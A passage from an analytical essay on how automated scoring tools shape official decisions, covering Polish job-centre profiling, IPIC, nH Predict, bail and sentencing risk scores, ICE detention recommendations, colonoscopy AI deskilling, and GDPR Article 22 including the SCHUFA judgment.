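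Jędrzej Niklas, a researcher who studied the system, reports in *Poland*, an article for the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decisions, that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a result they had changed. As in Keller's office, confirming a wrong result carried no comparable risk. A cautious clerk could therefore doubt a profile and still confirm it, and the unemployed person would never learn of those doubts.

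This evidence comes from what staff told researchers. Some may have found it easier to mention their supervisors or workload than to admit that they had not thought about the case. However, the ministry reproduced the green warning in its own handbook for job centres, so the evidence for it does not depend on staff accounts.

### Help tied to the category

The law attached a list of services to each profile. A counsellor who thought that a woman in profile III would benefit from an ordinary training course had to change the woman's profile before offering it, and had to justify and record the change. Keller's software only recommended an outcome, whereas a Polish profile also limited the services a counsellor could offer.

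The categories also served to ration money, so the boundaries between the profiles depended on the budget as well as on people's needs. In 2011 fewer than 13 per cent of registered unemployed people received any active help. An internal ministry report stated that the shares of people in the three profiles should be as close as possible to 20, 60 and 20 per cent, and officials adjusted the scoring formula to produce that division. They later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15. In practice far fewer people than intended were placed in profile I.

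A person in profile III therefore received what looked like an individual assessment of their "employment potential", but it partly reflected how much help the state was willing to pay for. An override could make someone eligible for a course but could not create a place on it.

### Whether counsellors agreed or gave in

Counsellors probably doubted more profiles than the low override rate suggests. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny), in *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), cites a ministry survey of all job centres in which almost 45 per cent of respondents said that profiling did not help them direct assistance better, about 35 per cent found it useful, and the rest could not say. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, likewise found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule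 it, which they attribute partly to policy and to the way offices were organised.

This does not prove that counsellors thought particular results were wrong. Someone can consider the whole exercise pointless and still have no objection to most of its results, particularly when there is little help to hand out.

Counsellors also influenced results without overriding them. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record, although both often came up in interviews. One counsellor said that for a homeless person she ticked "too much competition" if the main problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Staff in the same office made sure that some homeless people were placed in profile III whatever their score. Counsellors had to make similar choices when someone said they would commute for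 three hours a day, but only for good pay.

The program turned the counsellors' choices about which answers to tick into points, and the ministry's statistics counted the result as agreement. The override rate therefore makes the program look more influential than it was. This hidden discretion did not necessarily help the people concerned, because no legal rule guided it and they could not challenge an answer they had never seen the counsellor tick.

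Offices also differed widely in how often staff changed profiles. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, collected data from 35 job centres in 2015. According to Trybunał Konstytucyjny's summary of the findings, staff in some offices changed profiles fairly often and on their own initiative, while staff in others almost never did, or only when the unemployed person applied in writing. Even offices with similar numbers of unemployed people differed, so workload cannot be the whole explanation. Niklas found that some clerks treated the computer's answer as final, others used it as one part of a broader diagnosis, and others adjusted the profile to suit what the person wanted.

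All these Polish offices had the same program, the same warning and the same duty to justify changes, which made disagreement harder, but some were still willing to disagree. This suggests that local managers had considerable influence on whether staff felt able to do so. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, accordingly treats technology as one of four groups of factors that shape human oversight, alongside policy, organisation and professionalism.

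### What the Constitutional Tribunal decided in 2018

In December 2016 Poland's Ombudsman asked the Constitutional Tribunal to review the profiling rules. He objected that unemployed people had no adequate way to appeal against a profile, and that the statute let a minister decide which personal data the offices would use.

The Tribunal ruled unanimously on 6 June 2018. It rejected the complaint about appeals, holding that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile. It accepted the complaint about data. Under the constitution, the state can require people to provide personal information only on the basis of a statute, and a statute that lets a minister make rules must give the minister proper guidance. The provision on profiling met neither requirement, so the Tribunal struck it down, delaying the effect by 12 months (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *The management of assistance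 intended for the unemployed*, 2018, official English text).

The Tribunal ruled against the system because the government had put the rules in the wrong kind of legal act. It did not hold that counsellors had surrendered their judgement to the program, or that the scoring was discriminatory. However, the state audit office later called the exclusion of people in profile III discriminatory, and the government abolished profiling in 2019.

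On the day of the judgment, the Tribunal also sent parliament and the ministry a list of other defects (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt S 3/18*, 2018). One was that neither the statute nor the ministerial regulation specified whether the computer's result was binding or whether counsellors could correct it. The ministry had called the questionnaire merely auxiliary, but this depended on the counsellors' power to correct the result. That power had no clear basis in law and appeared only in the tools that staff used, including the ministry's handbook. The Tribunal wanted parliament to settle the question by statute, because a fully automated procedure would have required additional safeguards.

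### IPIC and the price of a rejection

The UK Home Office uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends cases and actions to immigration caseworkers. Privacy International, a London-based charity, obtained training manuals for IPIC through freedom of information requests and published them in 2024. The manuals show that, much as in the Polish case, caseworkers have to justify disagreeing with the program more fully than agreeing with it. When IPIC makes a recommendation about returning someone to their home country, a caseworker who agrees clicks a button to accept it and confirms that other Home Office records are up to date. A caseworker who disagrees has to tick boxes giving the reasons and write an explanation.

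Privacy International fears that caseworkers will rubber-stamp recommendations from the Home Office's IPIC tool because accepting them is so much easier than rejecting them. If a caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation, a migrant can move a step closer to removal without anyone having to write down a reason. The Home Office describes IPIC as a rules-based tool for organising work and says that caseworkers consider every recommendation on its merits.

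The manuals show that rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it, but not whether caseworkers accept recommendations to avoid the form or because they think the recommendations are sound. One could test this by requiring the same amount of writing for both choices and checking whether caseworkers reject more recommendations.

### nH Predict and the length of a stay

In the United States, the dispute over nH Predict concerns an alleged target for agreeing with the program, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. The program's developer, naviHealth, belongs to the UnitedHealth group, which sells private insurance plans under Medicare, the public programme for older people.

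In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, the families of two deceased patients allege that the company expected employees to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the nH Predict tool estimated, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family says the insurer stopped paying for his care while he still needed it, and that they paid for it themselves for about a year until he died.

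If the allegation about the target is true, these employees were far more constrained than the Polish counsellors, who risked criticism if they overrode the tool but had no target for agreeing with it. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the program helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

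The complaint also states that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, and it treats this as the program's error rate. But it estimates that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. Those who do probably have stronger cases than most, so the reversal rate does not measure how many denials were wrong overall.

In February 2025 the federal district court dismissed several claims because Medicare law displaced them, but it let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. The plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and did not mention artificial intelligence. At that stage a court assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so it did not decide how employees used nH Predict or whether the 1 per cent target existed.

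A Senate subcommittee investigated the same business separately. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), its majority staff's report, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 per cent of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. Refusals became more common as the company automated more of its process, but the figures do not show whether employees refused care because they had to follow an estimate or because they agreed with it.

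### Kentucky judges and the cost of a visible mistake

A recommendation can also make a decision easier by protecting the decision-maker from blame. A judge who releases a defendant before trial risks public criticism if that person commits a violent crime. An unnecessary detention never comes to light, so judges have a personal reason to be strict, even if they think release is the better decision.

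In 2011 Kentucky began recommending that judges release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without requiring money. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright compared cases with and without this recommendation to separate its effect from that of the information in the risk score. For cases near the boundary between the two groups, the recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by about 40 per cent.

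Albright thinks the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a violent offence, the judge could point out that release was recommended for such defendants. Her data are consistent with this, but she could not observe what judges were thinking. Some may have read the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature wanted, or treated it as expert advice.

The recommendation constrained Kentucky judges only lightly, since they could depart from it by giving a reason, and many did. In an earlier paper, Albright found that they were more likely to depart from it for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Judges also drifted back towards their old habits over the following years. If the recommendation worked by giving judges cover, some of those who followed it already leaned towards release, and it made that decision safer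 rather than changing their minds or pressuring them. The fear of blame that discouraged Polish counsellors from overruling the program may have led Kentucky judges to accept a recommendation that helped defendants.

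## How a tool's influence grows or fades over the years

In the years after Kentucky's judges began receiving release recommendations, they drifted back to their old habits, the opposite of what Simoncini's claim predicts. A proper test of the claim would follow the same decision-makers from before the tool was introduced until several years afterwards, and very few studies come close. A 2025 study of Polish doctors followed the same people, but for only about six months. Studies of American courts and immigration offices cover many years, but they mostly count decisions rather than follow individuals, and some of the judges and officers will have left and been replaced.

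Much of the growth in a tool's influence would not show up in how often staff override it. Staff can forget how to decide without the tool, and managers can extend it to new groups or change its settings. The records an office uses to check the tool can also come to repeat the tool's own output.

### Losing the skill to decide alone

An official can override a recommendation only if he can form his own view of the case. When the software arrives, Mr Keller has spent years reading payslips and can tell an unusual payday from an undeclared job. After five years of confirming recommendations, he may be slower at this and less sure of himself, and a colleague who joined in the third year may never have learned it. Both still have the override button, and the statute still gives them discretion. Even though nobody has altered the software, it now has more influence over their decisions.

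The main evidence on how a tool's influence changes over time comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the unaided examinations from the three months or so before the system arrived with those from the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the system arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

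Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, when working without the AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 per cent. The fall was six percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be small or large. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Most of the doctors did worse, and four did better.

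Something other than the AI may have caused the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, argued in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this increase in workload might explain the result. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, which can happen when an unusually good few months give way to ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

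Even if the AI was responsible, "loss of skill" may be the wrong name for what happened. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience and still did almost half of their examinations without the system, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and felt less responsible, when they worked alone. They cite an experiment on mammograms in which physicians detected less when they expected AI support. Attention might recover soon after the tool is removed, but a lost skill would need retraining. The study ended too early to show which happened, and it included no beginners, who have the most to lose if a tool does the work from their first day.

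### Thinner files and wider use

A tool can also shape the information left for people to judge. The Polish profiling program had no entry for homelessness. If a counsellor recorded only what the program asked for, a colleague reading the file could not see what was missing. In Keller's office, older files contain letters and notes from before the software. Over the years, more claimants will have files that began after the software arrived, and an official who wants to rely less on the score will find little else to rely on. This effect is plausible, but the Polish research shows only what the form left out, not whether files came to contain less over time.

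Organisations often extend a tool to people or decisions it was not designed for. Catalonia, for example, extended RisCanvi from violent offenders to all inmates. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) observe in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that American authorities now use predictions of reoffending for bail, sentencing, probation, prison placement and parole. With each extension the tool influences more decisions, even if the people who read its output defer to it no more than before.

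Extending a tool to new cases can also change how reliable its warnings are. Suppose the benefits office first runs its software only on 1,000 files that staff already find suspicious, and that 200 of these claimants have undeclared income. The software flags 150 of the 200 and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, so about 65% of its warnings are right. The office then runs it on 1,000 ordinary claimants, of whom only 20 have undeclared income. With the same error rates, it flags 15 of them and 98 honest claimants, so about 13% of its warnings are right. Because the warning looks the same on screen, an official who learned to trust it in the first period would now be suspending mostly honest claimants.

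### Records that repeat the tool's output

Keller's managers will want to know whether the software works. The easiest check is to compare its warnings with the office's decisions, but the officials made those decisions after reading the warnings, so agreement between the two may reflect the software's influence rather than its accuracy.

Suppose that in the first year the software flags 100 claimants, of whom 60 have undeclared income and 40 do not. Busy officials read the full file in only 20 cases, picked without any pattern. In eight of those cases the warning is wrong, and the officials reject it. They confirm the other 92 warnings and suspend the payments. Four of the 32 people whose payments they wrongly suspended complain and win. The office records the remaining 88 as cases of undeclared income, and the manager tells staff that the software was right 88 per cent of the time.

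Staff are reassured and read only ten full files the next year. The software has not improved, but its recorded accuracy rises.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 100 | 100 |
| Claimants who really have undeclared income | 60 | 60 |
| Full files that officials read | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong warnings that officials reject | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong suspensions reversed after a complaint | 4 | 4 |
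| Warnings that the records count as right | 88 | 92 |

The supplier then retrains the software on the first year's records. Suppose 30 of the 40 honest claimants had merely had their payday moved, like Mrs Dunn, and that nine of these cases were put right by officials or through complaints. The other 21 stay in the records as people who hid income. The software would learn from these records that 70 per cent of flagged claimants with a moved payday have undeclared income, although none of these 30 did. It would probably give the next claimant in Mrs Dunn's position a higher score than it gave her.

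The records also leave out what the software misses. If 20 other claimants had undeclared income but received no warning, nobody looked at their files, and the office counts them as honest. The records then show that the software caught every case, although it caught 60 of 80.

The loop arises because the office treats its own decisions as the truth. It would weaken if, each year, someone who had not seen the scores fully investigated a random sample of files, including files with no warning. A court can use later arrests as a more independent measure, but not for the people it locks up. Stevenson and Doleac could not evaluate reoffending among Virginia's sex offenders because most of them were in prison for the whole follow-up period.

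A tool can also look more helpful because people have become worse at working without it. Before the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months afterwards, the same doctors found them in 25.3 per cent of the patients they examined with AI and 22.4 per cent of those they examined without it. Comparing only the two later rates makes the system look helpful, even though both are below the earlier rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group were also using it on other patients. This is a hypothesis, and the gap between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent was not statistically significant after adjustment.

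### The immigration tool that stopped recommending release

Managers can change a tool's effect immediately by changing what it may recommend. In 2013 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using a program, the Risk Classification Assessment, on people it arrested. The statute says that the government "may" detain a person while it decides whether to deport them, or "may" release them on a bond of at least 1,500 dollars or on conditions. ICE did not dispute that this calls for an individual assessment. The program rated each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, and recommended release without bond, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. An ICE officer then made the decision. According to the article *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, the program was meant to discourage officers from detaining low-risk people.

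In 2015 ICE apparently removed its program's option to recommend bond, and in June 2017 it removed the option to recommend release. After that, the program could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, although Congress had not changed the statute.

In February 2020 two detained men, Jose Velesaca and Abraham Uzategui, brought a class action, *Velesaca v. Decker*, in the federal court in Manhattan. They alleged that ICE's New York office had secretly adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody. David Hausman, a political scientist, had analysed ICE records that the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had obtained under freedom of information law. Judge Hellerstein set out Hausman's figures in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020).

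| New York office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: released | 2,227 of 13,532 (16%) | 109 of 6,788 (under 2%) |
| All cases: bond set | 1,719 of 13,532 (13%) | 4 of 6,901 (under 0.1%) |
| Low risk on both measures: released | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
| Low risk on both measures: bond set | 61 of 874 (7%) | 3 of 322 (1%) |
| Low risk on both measures: detained without bond | 465 of 874 (53%) | 310 of 322 (96%) |

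ICE denied that the policy existed and said its officers considered every case individually. It pointed out that 2,108 of its 2,477 New York arrests in 2019 were of people with a conviction or pending charges, and that more people nationwide were failing to appear for hearings. It also said that the program was referring more cases to supervisors and that officers were departing from the program's recommendations more often.

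Hellerstein replied that none of this, including the increases in referrals and in departures from the recommendation, explained why refusals of release had risen so abruptly. ICE had not argued that the people it arrested suddenly became more dangerous in 2017, and its records showed more arrests of people with no criminal background. He concluded that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed. This settled the main dispute for the time being, because ICE accepted that such a policy would conflict with the statute and its own regulations. He granted a preliminary injunction on 31 March 2020 and gave full reasons on 4 May. Until the case ended, the New York office could not apply stricter practices on release than those it had used before 6 June 2017.

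The injunction concerned the office's practices in general, and nobody at the office restored the old program. NYCLU's *Petitioners' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce* (2020), filed that December, quotes an ICE official who testified that "we didn't change any practices" beyond adding a worksheet for officers' reasons. Officers still took the altered program's recommendation into account. The plaintiffs' lawyers had also found a second change from June 2017, in the scoring. Before the change, people who had entered the country unlawfully after 2014 received 14 points for their manner of entry, those who had entered unlawfully earlier received none, and those whose entry date was unknown received one. Afterward, all three groups appeared to receive 14, more than the ten needed for a high-risk rating.

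The parties settled in March 2022, and ICE agreed to decide each case individually, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022). Three years later the lawyers returned to court. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported: ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back in Effect in New York* (2025) records their claim that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8 per cent. Hellerstein again ordered ICE to comply. Newsday reported that he wrote that, judging by the statistics, the office had not changed its practices. His order extends the monitoring of ICE by a day for every day it fails to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law and Enforce New Yorkers' Right to Release*.

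The program probably did not take over these decisions. After June 2017, officers detained 96 per cent of the people it had rated as low risk, so its risk ratings mattered less than before. The agency had decided to detain people and altered the recommendations to match. According to an internal email, all the program's recommendations "will now be compliant" with the president's 2017 orders on immigration enforcement. The records cannot show how many officers would have detained everyone without the altered recommendations, because the new policy took effect at the same time.

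The change still affected what an officer could do with the program. Before 2015, an officer who wanted to release somebody could cite a recommendation to do so. After June 2017 the program no longer recommended release, so every release had to be the officer's own idea or a supervisor's. The Polish labour ministry had similar control through its scoring formula. Someone who studies only how often officials agree with a tool will miss this kind of control. ICE even cited its officers' growing number of departures from the program's recommendations as a sign of independence, at a time when the office was releasing almost nobody.

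### Courts where the influence faded

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases from Kentucky, where a 2011 law had made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges considerably changed how they set bail, but they released only slightly more defendants before trial. Both changes then faded as judges returned to their previous habits. The larger effect that Albright found applied only to cases near the boundary between two risk groups.

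Virginia's courts added risk scores to their sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent offences, a low score led to a recommendation against jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended range. Judges kept the final say. To test whether the scores influenced judges, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below a cut-off with those just above it, who were almost identical except for the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for an alternative to custody were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Sex offenders just above their cut-off received sentences 34 per cent longer.

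The judges were therefore reading the scores. But they followed fewer than half of the recommendations to send nonviolent offenders to an alternative, and they appeared to use the scores less over the years. Stevenson and Doleac take this to mean that judges did not find the scores useful. Compared with similar cases outside the scheme, nonviolent offenders as a whole were as likely to go to prison as before, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the version of the study published in 2024, they again found that judges' discretion had greatly limited the tool's impact.

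Much of the disagreement was about age. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' probability of going to jail or prison would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It actually rose by four. The judges were weighing blame as well as risk, and a prediction of reoffending does not measure blame.

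The statewide average hides large differences between courts, so a tool's influence can fade across a state but stay strong in some courtrooms. In the courts that responded most to the tool, the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences widened, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same high score.

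Poland also had more overrides in the later count than in the early one, which goes against the capture claim, but they remained too rare to affect most unemployed people.

### Why some tools take hold

Polish counsellors and Kentucky judges both had to justify overriding their tools, but only the judges overrode them often, so the duty to give reasons does not explain the difference by itself. A judge has no supervisor to fear, and writing reasons is a normal part of the job. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that a risk tool is unlikely to change policy unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from it.

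The American Constitution Society's *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018) presents a report in which Stevenson and Doleac argue that the way Kentucky and Virginia choose their judges gives those judges reasons to appear tough on crime. Recommendations to release people conflicted with that incentive. *Judging Risk*, a law review article on how judges use risk assessment, reports that a federal judge found local judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from the pretrial service's release recommendations as much as 66 per cent of the time. A recommendation can also give judges cover for leniency, which may help to explain why sex offenders in Virginia received shorter sentences on average after the state adopted its tool, although the designers had allowed it only to raise sentences.

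A score can gain more influence when it is nearly all the official knows about the person. A judge hears lawyers argue the case, often with the defendant in the room, and most judges sentenced people for years before any tool existed, whereas Keller has a screen and an unopened letter. Concern for reputation can also limit a score's influence. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of judges' pretrial decisions, starts from the concern that a score which misrepresents a person's risk can damage the standing of the official who relies on it. A judge who must defend a decision in open court has more reason to worry about this than a clerk whose notice uses standard wording.

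These explanations rest on comparisons between different countries, professions and tools, and no study has changed one condition while keeping the others fixed. They do suggest that a tool's influence depends on arrangements that people can change. If Virginia required judges to get approval before departing from a score, as Keller must, a tool they had largely stopped using could begin to determine sentences, even if its formula stayed the same.

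## Data protection law: when a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, but the idea is older. In 1978 France restricted the use of automated profiles in court rulings, and a 1995 EU directive contained a forerunner of Article 22.

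The rule covers private lenders and employers as well as public offices. A separate directive governs the police, prosecutors and authorities that carry out criminal penalties. Its Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that harm a person, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards.

### The three conditions

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effect is serious enough. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. "Automated processing" includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their income, health or behaviour.

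A legal effect is a change in a person's rights or legal status. In guidelines finalised in February 2018, the EU's national data protection authorities gave refusal of housing benefit as an example. An effect is "similarly significant" if it seriously alters a person's circumstances without changing their rights, as when a bank refuses a loan it had no duty to grant.

Mrs Dunn's case clearly meets two of the conditions, because the benefits office decided to suspend her allowance and the suspension affected a legal right. Article 22 therefore protects her only if that decision was based "solely" on automated processing, which depends on what Mr Keller contributed when he confirmed the recommendation.

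### Exceptions and safeguards

A solely automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person concerned, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A benefits office that wanted to suspend payments by computer alone would normally need a law authorising this, and that law must include suitable measures to protect the people affected.

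Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The organisation must also tell people that it uses automated decision-making and give them meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the extent of this duty in 2025 in case C-203/22.

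Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits such decisions or only lets people object to them. The difference matters to someone like Mrs Dunn, who does not know that software was involved and so would never object. In December 2023 the Court of Justice settled the point, holding that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes it.

### The gap and the 2018 guidelines

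If Keller's confirmation counts as a human decision, these special protections do not apply. Mrs Dunn keeps the GDPR's general rights, such as seeing her data and correcting errors in it. But the office needs no special legal authority for an automated decision, and it can answer a request for human intervention by saying that a human has already intervened. Wagner wanted legislators to close this loophole.

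The 2018 guidelines try to close this gap by interpreting "solely". Under them, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For human oversight to be more than a token gesture, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. When organisations assess the risks of a system, they should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

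Keller is competent to judge a payslip and has some authority, although he needs his team leader's approval to use it. But he did not consider all the relevant data, because he never opened the letter. On a strict reading of the guidelines, the suspension was solely automated, though it might not have been if he had spent two more minutes on the file. Whether Article 22 applies could therefore vary from one claimant to the next, even with the same software in the same office.

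The guidelines do not bind courts, and they focus on what the human reviewer considered before deciding, which leaves few traces. A record that Keller clicked "confirm" at 11.42 does not show what he read or thought beforehand. The Court of Justice later focused on the score instead.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how creditworthy people are. It predicts how likely a person is to repay a loan by looking at how people with similar characteristics behaved in the past. A woman called OQ in the court papers failed to get a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked the company for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong.

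SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights because it regarded them as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

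In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union examined the three conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's ability to pay. It found it undisputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and treated the "solely automated" condition as met.

The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. The score therefore affected the person at least significantly. Since it played a "determining role" in whether the bank granted credit, producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

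The Court supported this reading by arguing that a narrower one would allow Article 22 to be circumvented. If the score were only a preparatory step and the bank's refusal the only decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score's logic to OQ, because it would have taken no automated decision. The bank might have to explain it but could not, since banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. OQ would then lose the protection that Article 22 is meant to provide.

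The Court therefore held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. Such scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the only candidate in German law was sufficient, because that provision regulated how businesses use scores and not how agencies produce them. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court. It added that national law authorising automated decisions must also respect the GDPR's general principles and its rules on when processing is lawful.

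Under the 2018 guidelines, a court would ask what the bank employee did with OQ's application. Under SCHUFA, it can instead treat the score itself as the decision, and the score is calculated without human involvement. In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the legal scholar Nathan Genicot notes that the Court seems to have swapped two of the conditions. In discussing how serious the effect is, it asked whether the score determines the outcome, although that question helps establish whether there is a decision at all.

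The phrase "in almost all cases" is the Wiesbaden court's description of how German banks lend, which the Court of Justice did not examine. In this procedure, the national court establishes the facts and the Court of Justice interprets EU law in light of them. A lender that shows it treats scores differently could avoid the same result.

### How much reliance is enough

The phrase "draws strongly" comes from the Wiesbaden court's question, and the Court of Justice adopted it without defining it. The Court also used "determining role", which sounds more demanding, since an official can draw strongly on a score and still decide on other grounds. The Court did not need to choose between the two phrases because a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. It would have to choose if the figure were, say, 60 per cent.

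Counting refusals may also mislead. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications from people with poor scores and refuse 960. At the first, software rejects all 1,000 based on the score, and a manager later approves 40. At the second, loan officers read each application before they see the score, and they refuse 960 because of unstable income or existing debts. The refusal rates are the same, but the score settles the outcome only at the first bank. A judge who looked only at "almost all cases" would treat the two alike. The phrase "draws strongly" suggests that the bank's reliance on the score is what matters.

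One way to measure reliance is to compare applicants just above and just below the bank's cut-off, as Stevenson and Doleac did with defendants in Virginia. If the approval rate falls from 70 to 5 per cent at the cut-off, the score largely determines who is approved. If it falls from 40 to 35 per cent, loan officers are probably weighing other things. A rejected customer would need the bank's data to make this comparison.

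The finding also concerned only poor scores. A bank can refuse nearly everyone who scores badly and still examine good scorers closely. The score would then determine the outcome for poor scorers, but someone refused despite a good score could hardly argue that the score had determined their refusal.

Genicot also points out that the same score may be a decision when one bank uses it as the sole criterion, and just information when another bank weighs it with other evidence. This is a problem for credit agencies because the GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions before processing their data, a point he takes from the scholars Reuben Binns and Michael Veale. When SCHUFA calculates a score, it may not know how each customer will use it, and employers and insurers use credit scores too. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He cites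 the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives consumers access to their scores and the main factors that lowered them, however others use the scores.

A rule that ignored how lenders use scores would be simpler to apply, but Article 22 would no longer depend on a score's actual influence. Even a score that a lender received and ignored would count as a decision about the applicant. SCHUFA responded to the judgment by stressing that, according to its customers, its scores are important but usually not the only deciding factor. If a score's legal status depends on its use, both the agency and its customers have a reason to describe that use as modest.

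### Tools used within one organisation

The circumvention argument fits a case with a separate agency, a bank and a consumer. But the benefits office runs its own software and employs Keller, so Mrs Dunn can put her questions to a single organisation with access to both the score and the file. One could argue that she therefore does not need the SCHUFA rule.

But the same gap can arise inside one organisation. If Keller's signature makes the suspension a human decision and the score is only a preparatory step, the office doesn't have to explain the software's logic to her, although it could get an explanation from its supplier. It would also be odd if a score counted as a decision when a public office bought it but not when the office calculated it in-house. The wording of Article 22 draws no such distinction.

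Austria's Supreme Administrative Court faced this situation two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. The public employment service, the AMS, had developed a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work from data such as age, sex, education, health and employment history. The program put people with at least a 66 per cent chance of working for 90 days within seven months in a high-prospects group. It put those with less than a 25 per cent chance of working for 180 days within two years in a low-prospects group, and everybody else in a middle group. The AMS wanted to concentrate expensive support, such as training, on the middle group. As in Poland, counsellors were to have the final say.

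The program was due to start nationwide in January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited it, partly because it feared that counsellors would routinely adopt the results. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December, relying on the counsellors' final say and on the AMS's instructions to them not to simply accept the program's result.

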